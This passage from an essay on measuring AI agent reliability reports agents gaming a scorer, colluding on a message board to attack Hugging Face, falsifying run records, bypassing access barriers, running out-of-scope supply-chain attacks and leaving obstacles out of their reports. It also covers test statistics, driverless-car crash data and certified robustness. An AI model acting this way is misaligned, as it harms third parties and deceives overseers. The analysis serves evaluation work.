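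A fixed set of attacks may also make a new model look more robust than it is. Gray Swan took its 1,810 attacks from competitions that it held up to April 2026, months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the attackers could not adapt to that model. OpenAI acknowledges a related bias in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get help that the model should refuse. It generated many of the test prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models do worse on them. To check that the newer model could resist attacks beyond those it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in training.

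Automated attackers can adapt, but they still miss some weaknesses. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent runs and let its own attacker, Shade, insert text at places an outsider could reach. An attack counted only if the agent could carry it out in a single turn, so the test left out slower manipulation. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so another model might resist its attacks only because they are suited to Claude.

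OpenAI has a stricter rule for jailbreaks in long conversations. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This is pass^n against an attacker, and it would be a sensible standard for prompt injection too. A claim of human-level resistance would also need a human baseline, since office workers fall for fraudulent emails. Even if agents and workers were fooled equally often, an email that fools one clerk may not fool the next, whereas identical copies of an agent share their weaknesses.

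### Finishing the job within its authorised scope

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. A consultant who finishes a market report by breaking into a competitor's computers has not done the job competently, however good the report is. The authorised scope of a task is the systems, data and actions that the agent has permission to use. If the success rate is calculated without regard to scope, the consultant's report counts as a success. If an agent finishes 90% of its tasks but goes outside its authorised scope in a tenth of the tasks it finishes, its success rate within scope is 81%.

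Test designers have started to measure unauthorised actions directly. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve a task's goal as cheating. Every model it had tested on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

OpenAI also tests agents on office work in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management programs. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make mistakes easy, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user.

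| Share of runs with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

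The newer model does much better, and with the policy in force its remaining violations are mostly leaks and payments. These are hard cases, so the rates should be lower in ordinary office work. But a 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions would be alarming in a human clerk, and the policy barely reduced GPT-6 Astra's overall violation rate.

In another OpenAI test, the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these cases were minor, and OpenAI had switched off the system-level controls that would probably have blocked some of them. The test is hard to interpret as a measure of competence because employers often want persistence. A good assistant who is blocked looks for another permitted way to do the task, but doesn't bypass the restriction.

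The person who sets a task can leave unclear what the agent is allowed to do. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible contributing cause. Better instructions would help, but no list can name every forbidden target, and a competent security tester would assume that an unlisted company is off limits.

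### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

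On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a stated weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI unintentionally gave many of the agents impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

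Within hours, the agents could produce the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained this way, so they set out to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and gained the ability to run their own programs on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the run records they evaluated, always on a small scale.

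The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, but they were 58% of those that used the message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A violation rate averaged over all the runs would have hidden how likely agents were to join in once they met the others.

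The conditions were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. Impossible tasks also gave the agents an incentive that most office jobs lack, although being assigned an impossible task is not permission to break in. The investigation had limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, though it gave them over a thousand unredacted run records. They took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

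### GPT-6 Astra in simulation and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In a test inspired by the incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test software, where an agent could reach it only by attacking something outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. The later model, GPT-6 Astra, never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. The models ran without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI warns that zero attacks in this test does not establish that GPT-6 Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

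AISI's results in September 2026 bore out that warning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the test. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI saw no such attack from GPT-5.5, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI tested that model on a smaller set.

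So GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Both findings can be correct, because the two tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed their limits. Some of the difference may also come from skill, since AISI's headline rate counts only completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra also carried out other unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate. As with KataGo, a good result on one known weakness did not guarantee a good result on another.

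GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The headline figure therefore makes some of the runs look worse than they were. But whoever ordered the test could not have authorised an attack on other people's software, and a few complete attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

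OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. AISI considers the main limitation that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. After reviewing the run records and earlier incidents, AISI concluded that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

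In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, over concerns that the model exceeded its authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model was involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it should have been offline.

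Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. It would have looked like an improvement if judged only by its success rate. But training that rewards an agent for pushing through obstacles can apparently also make it push through deliberate ones.

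Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for future versions and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An employer who relies on those reports to catch violations will probably miss some.

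### Probability times severity

A violation rate is only half of a risk estimate, because reading a colleague's calendar and wiping a customer database both count as one violation. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. The usual formula is

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity of a violation.

OpenAI has measured something close to the first term by simulating its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for behaviour of severity three or higher in 54,218 tasks, or one in about 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags. In one case GPT-6 Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to bypass a safeguard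 on a live system. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day would get about six such flags daily, though a flag does not prove that harm occurred.

Halving the number of violations halves the risk only if the average violation does the same damage as before. If a more capable agent does more than about 2.1 times as much damage when it goes wrong, the drop from 73 flags to 34 no longer reduces the risk. This could happen in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a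 better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test does suggest that the newer models could do things outside their scope that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

If, to take invented figures, each completed task is worth $100, an ordinary failure costs nothing, and a disaster costs $1 million, then a single disaster cancels the value of 10,000 completed tasks.

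| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Average income per task | $90 | $80 |
| Disaster rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average disaster cost per task | $1,000 | $10 |
| Average result per task | −$910 | +$70 |

The agent succeeds more often than the person, but its disasters make it lose a lot of money overall. Raising its success rate to 100% would add only $10 a task. To break even at its 90% success rate, it would have to cause no more than one disaster in about 11,000 tasks. To match the person's average earnings after losses, it would have to cause no more than one in 50,000. Somebody who tried both on 100 tasks would probably still choose the agent, because it has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster in that many tasks, and would then have earned about $9,000, compared with the person's $8,000.

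The calculation also assumes that the disaster rate stays constant. An attacker who finds an input that causes the disaster can reuse it, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 measured under normal conditions no longer applies.

Agents with the same average loss can differ greatly in their risk of catastrophe. Suppose one agent wastes $10 on every task, and another wastes nothing but has a one-in-ten-million chance per task of causing a $100 million loss. Both cost $10 a task on average. A firm worth $5 million could budget for the first agent's losses, but a $100 million loss would bankrupt it without warning. The firm might reasonably pay extra for the first agent, or set a limit on the chance of ruin as well as on the average loss. If the harm includes deaths, its dollar value is also open to dispute.

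Copies of one agent make this worse because they can fail together. If 1,000 copies each do one task a day, with a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000, there is one disaster a day on average. If their failures are independent, ten or more disasters would happen on the same day about once in ten million days. If they all fail together for the same reason, the average is still one a day, but one day in 1,000 has a thousand disasters, at a cost of $1 billion, and the other days have none. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much closer to the second case, since hundreds of them joined within about a day of one another after reading the same message board.

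## How much testing would show a low failure rate

The agent that earned $100 a task but occasionally caused a $1 million disaster would lose money if it caused more than one disaster in about 11,000 tasks. An employer would need to see about 33,000 tasks without a disaster to have good evidence that the rate was that low. The calculation behind this figure works for any kind of failure.

### Runs without a failure

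Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. Its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, so 100 such runs are only weak evidence that the rate is lower than 1%. Its chance of completing 299 runs without a failure is just under 5%, so 299 such runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

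In general, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

n is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If n runs all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table converts n into working time for tasks that take a person eight hours, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year.

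| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Human working hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,392 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 23,960 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 240,000 | 120 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 24 million | 12,000 |

The third row shows how much testing the guarantee about deleting only Amazon's cookies would need. Agents usually work faster than people and can run in parallel, so running the tests may take much less time than the table suggests. Checking the results may still take a long time. If an expert needs 15 minutes per result, the last row requires about 375 working years of checking.

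A tester can also decide in advance to allow some failures, but this requires more runs. For a limit of 1 in 100, the test needs 299 runs if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, and 628 if two are allowed.

Good agents often fail the strict version of the test. An agent that fails once in 200 runs has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 100 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 5,800 runs. Developers therefore have a reason to adjust the agent and try again, which weakens the evidence. If three versions that each fail exactly 1% of the time take the test, there is a 14% chance that at least one passes.

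The scorer matters as well. If it overlooks 30% of failures, the tester needs 427 clean runs instead of 299.

### Why related tasks count for less

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. If 20 tasks use the same type of spreadsheet, an agent that misreads that type may fail all 20, and one that reads it correctly may pass all 20. The last 19 tasks then add little to what the first one showed.

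If an agent passed all eight attempts at every task in METR's suite, how high its true failure rate could still plausibly be would depend on whether we count attempts, tasks or families of similar tasks as the independent tests.

| Independent unit | Number | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1,840 | 0.16% |
| Task | 230 | 1.3% |
| Family | 80 | 3.7% |

The right answer is probably somewhere between the first row and the last. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent tests as

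N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of runs, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same family. With 23 runs per family and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,840 attempts are worth about 153 independent ones, which leaves a failure rate of about 2% open. But a perfect score contains no information about ρ, because runs that all succeed cannot show whether failures would have come together. A cautious evaluator would therefore use the 3.7%. Even that figure treats the 80 families as a random sample of the work the agent will do, and METR did not choose them by sampling anybody's job.

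Failures also bunch together in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues reanalysed records from several companies' tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, counting how often a car dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent. A standard analysis suggested that Waymo's rate was falling by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the bunching, they could not distinguish the decline from no change.

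### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would have to run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

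Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports figures from tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures turn up first, and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

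These arguments treat the software as a black box with a constant chance of failure on each input. If the chance changes over time, the problem gets harder. The arguments concern failure rates far below 1 in 1,000, so they don't rule out testing an agent against that limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. How low a rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the money they have.

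Butler and Finelli also identify an exception that applies to many agents. If a system receives few inputs in use but can be run quickly in tests, it may be testable even at very low failure rates. Suppose a payroll agent runs once a month, and its owner will accept a 1% chance of any failure in ten years. That limit allows about one failure in 12,000 runs, and 36,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show that the agent meets it. If each run takes an hour, 1,000 copies could finish in a day and a half.

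Butler and Finelli gave the exception little weight because their subject was real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second. They also warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now concerned the test software and the scorer. The payroll test would need 36,000 realistic payrolls with known correct answers. If the tester generated them all from the records of 80 companies, the test might provide little more evidence than 80 runs would.

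Even office work can require a very low failure rate if the volume is high. If a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day and wants less than a 10% chance of any disaster in a year, the disaster rate must be below about 1 in 35 million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 104 million runs without a disaster, which is 28 years of the company's own workload.

### What earlier evidence can add

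Testers rarely start from nothing, since they usually know something about how the system was built and how similar ones have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence, to work out how much this knowledge can help. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

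((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior opinion, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in 1,000. On this approach, the company with 10,000 tasks a day would need nine clean years instead of 28. Littlewood and Strigini note that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior belief is very strong.

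With a still equal to 1, prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free running. Someone who has tested a program for 1,000 hours without a failure, and wants even odds that it will last another million hours, needs a b of 999,000, so nearly all of their confidence comes from what they believed before the test.

A good record with earlier products can justify some prior belief, but usually not that much. If a developer's method has met its target for all n earlier products, and we start with no knowledge of the method, the probability that the next product also meets the target is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A good record combined with a long clean test supports a stronger claim than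 either alone, but in their view it still falls far short of demonstrating the low failure rates that aircraft need. Formal proof can add a different kind of evidence.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving has the best data for comparing a machine's failures with people's, because American authorities record both crashes and miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock made this kind of calculation well known with *Driving to Safety* (2016).

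Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes far longer. If driverless cars had 20% fewer fatal crashes per mile, a study would need roughly 10 to 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at 95% confidence. At Waymo's mid-2026 pace of just over 4 million miles a week, that would take about 50 to 60 years.

Less severe crashes are much more common, so it takes fewer miles of driving to measure their rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's own list, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Human Progress, its main findings include 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers have and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

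Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Waymo's headline comparison combines the two, so it does not show how much lower the rate of fatal crashes is.

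Results for single cities show how much the strength of the evidence depends on the expected number of crashes. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The last column gives the chance of seeing no serious crashes in each city if Waymo were exactly as safe as human drivers.

| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected from people | Chance of seeing none |
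|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The same 100% figure is strong evidence in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta, where the upper bound from the rule of three is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

The human crash rate depends on which drivers and roads it covers. People have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average could make the same fleet look good in one city and bad in another. Waymo uses local crash records for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. This adjustment seems fair, since Waymo must report even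 minor contact, but without it the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer cars changed the result much less. An earlier study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has a reliable crash rate for drivers who are always sober and attentive, because there are no records of how many miles such people drive. The published comparisons therefore show that Waymo is safer than human drivers as a group, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

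Independent results support Waymo's finding of fewer crashes, but not all of its numbers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. But Waymo's own count of injury crashes shows its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. Inconsistent rules about which crashes must be reported may explain some of the gap.

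Jang found that about half of the driverless crashes in the federal data, which cover all operators of driverless cars, involved an empty car, with nobody inside to injure. This accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often driverless and human crashes caused injuries. Empty cars probably make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would. They can't explain the figures entirely, because crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, and those depend much less on who is in the car.

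Employers have no comparison like Waymo's for office agents. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, meaning how much work the system did. To make such a comparison, a payroll department would have to count payrolls as well as mistakes, for both its staff and its agent, and define a mistake the same way for both.

### Whether the human error rate is a good enough target

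Showing that an agent is as reliable as people can be much easier than showing that it is nearly perfect. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks, though the figure is rough and METR used it only to try out another curve. If it holds for a simple office job, between 299 and 598 independent runs without a failure would show that an agent does no worse. If a second person normally checks the work and catches nine in ten mistakes, the office's error rate is ten times lower, and the agent would need about 3,000 to 6,000 such runs.

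The best argument for accepting the human failure rate as the standard is that people's reliability isn't guaranteed either. Employers let new staff handle payroll without 3,000 supervised attempts, and rejecting an agent that makes fewer mistakes than staff do would lead to more mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that because surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

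An agent with the same error rate as a human can still do more harm. Its mistakes may be more severe. If it is cheap to run, it may also do ten times as much work and so make ten times as many mistakes. The strongest reason to require a lower error rate than a human's is that copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once.

### A thousand copies of one agent

Shared failures matter even when each one is minor. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy of the same agent for one job a day, and each copy fails one day in 200.

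| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 5 | 5 |
| Most days | 1 to 10 failures | None |
| Worst day in 200 | About 12 failures | 1,000 failures |

Both agents have the same failure rate, but a support team that can repair 20 failures a day could cope with only the first. In the first case, the team would face more than 20 new failures on fewer than one day in ten million. In the second, a bad day would come about every 200 days and leave the team with a 50-day backlog.

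Some failures are likely to be independent, while others affect every copy at once. Even if only one tenth are shared, all 1,000 companies lose a day's work at once about every five and a half years.

People make shared mistakes too, for instance when a tax office publishes wrong guidance and payroll clerks follow it. But clerks differ from one another more than identical copies of an agent do, so some of them will probably notice the error.

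Running many copies of an agent at once is also a poor test for shared failures, such as every copy breaking when new tax rules take effect. If 1,000 copies each do one run a day for three ordinary days without failing, the 3,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the runs were independent. Failures that depend on the day have been tested just three times, and three clean days are consistent with a daily failure rate of up to 63%. Showing that shared failures happen on fewer than one day in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean days, or more than eight years, regardless of the number of copies. Testers can shorten this by simulating new tax rules and other changes, but they can simulate only the changes they think of.

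Using a second, different agent to check the first helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest if the same tasks are hard for both. If each agent independently fails on 1% of tasks, both fail on 1 in 10,000. But suppose 10% of tasks are hard for both agents, and each independently fails on 9.1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each still fails on 1% of tasks overall, but both fail on about 1 in 1,200.

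Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Agents built on the same model are likely to fail together even more often. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which such agents showed a strong tendency to fail on the same tasks.

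### When the model changes

A new version of an agent often arrives before testing has produced strong evidence about the old one. If a company gives an agent 100 tasks a day and its developer replaces the model every 120 days, the company has at most 12,000 runs of each version. Even if every run succeeded and the runs were independent, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 4,000, and the company would not have all 12,000 runs until the version was about to be replaced.

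Some of the old evidence should carry over, since the new version usually shares training data, tools and instructions with the old one. Suppose each run counts half as much after every change of model. The total can then never exceed 24,000 runs (12,000 + 6,000 + 3,000 and so on), so even a very long history without failures would only lower the limit from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 8,000. If runs kept 90% of their weight at each change, the limit would approach 1 in 40,000. Nobody knows the right percentage, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave about measuring similarity.

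Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may also introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much damage that fault could do. Failure-free runs from before the repair are no evidence that the new fault is absent. In their view, only a long period without failure after the repair could restore confidence.

Driving data have the same weakness. Waymo's 271 million miles come from more than one software release, and it decides separately whether each new release is safe enough. It presents the crash record mainly as a check on its process for approving releases. That is reasonable, but it means the claim about the next release relies on the good record of earlier ones, and it has the same limits as any argument from a track record.

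Test evidence would go out of date even sooner for agents that learn from their own work. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change that such an agent makes to itself and keeps as a repair that requires new tests. If an agent that does 100 tasks a day updated itself every night, and none of the earlier evidence carried over, a day without failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

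## Guarantees that do not rest on testing alone

A payroll agent without access to the bank cannot send money to the wrong account, and its owner can know this without 30,000 test runs. A mathematical proof can provide other guarantees, such as that a small change to an input will not change a decision. Each method replaces some of the testing with an assumption, so its guarantee holds only to the extent that the assumption is true where the agent works.

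### Certified robustness

Adversarial training made KataGo resist the attacks used in training, but a new attacker found another weakness. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

Randomized smoothing was the first method to make such guarantees practical for large neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established exactly how much protection it gives, after two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees. The method uses an ordinary image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

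An attacker who changes the picture slightly also shifts the noisy copies slightly. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the new collection of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the answers have to stay the same. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the chance that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the chance that it gives the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

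Suppose the classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", the noise has a σ of 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat". R is then 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would still label 99% of the copies "cat". If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the share of "cat" answers cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − d/σ). This lower bound is 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 50%, where the vote could flip, at 1.16. Such a classifier can exist, so nobody could prove a larger radius from these percentages alone. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside.

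Some testing is still necessary, because the only way to estimate p_A is to run the classifier on many noisy copies. If it labels all 1,000 copies "cat", then by the rule of three p_A is above 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is 1.37. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", R rises only to about 2.0.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The middle column shows how many pictures the system both classified correctly and could certify at that size of change.

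| Size of change allowed | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise protects against larger changes to the image but hides more of it, so accuracy falls even without an attack. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if a system mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate for "dog" can still be valid.

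*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that use other kinds of noise to certify differently shaped sets of changes. It also describes negative results about the method. Agents, however, mostly read text, where a small change is much harder to define.

Suppose a filter checks emails before an agent reads them. It makes many copies of each email, keeping each word with a 10% chance, and classifies each copy as hostile or harmless. If an attacker adds k words to a hostile email, a share 0.9ᵏ of the copies will contain none of the added words. A filter that labelled 90% of the original copies hostile must therefore label at least 0.9 × 0.9ᵏ of the new ones hostile. This share stays above half for up to five added words. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds a paragraph, and the filter has to judge every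 email from about a tenth of its words.

A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "don't" to "pay this invoice" should change what the agent does, while a fraudster can make the same request in completely different words. Voting is also difficult because two runs of an agent rarely produce the same sequence of actions, so there may be no most common answer to return. It works better on a narrow question, such as whether to approve a payment. A company could then claim that no five added words would turn a particular rejection into an approval, which is useful but much weaker than claiming that the agent handles hostile email safely.

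### Abstaining when unsure

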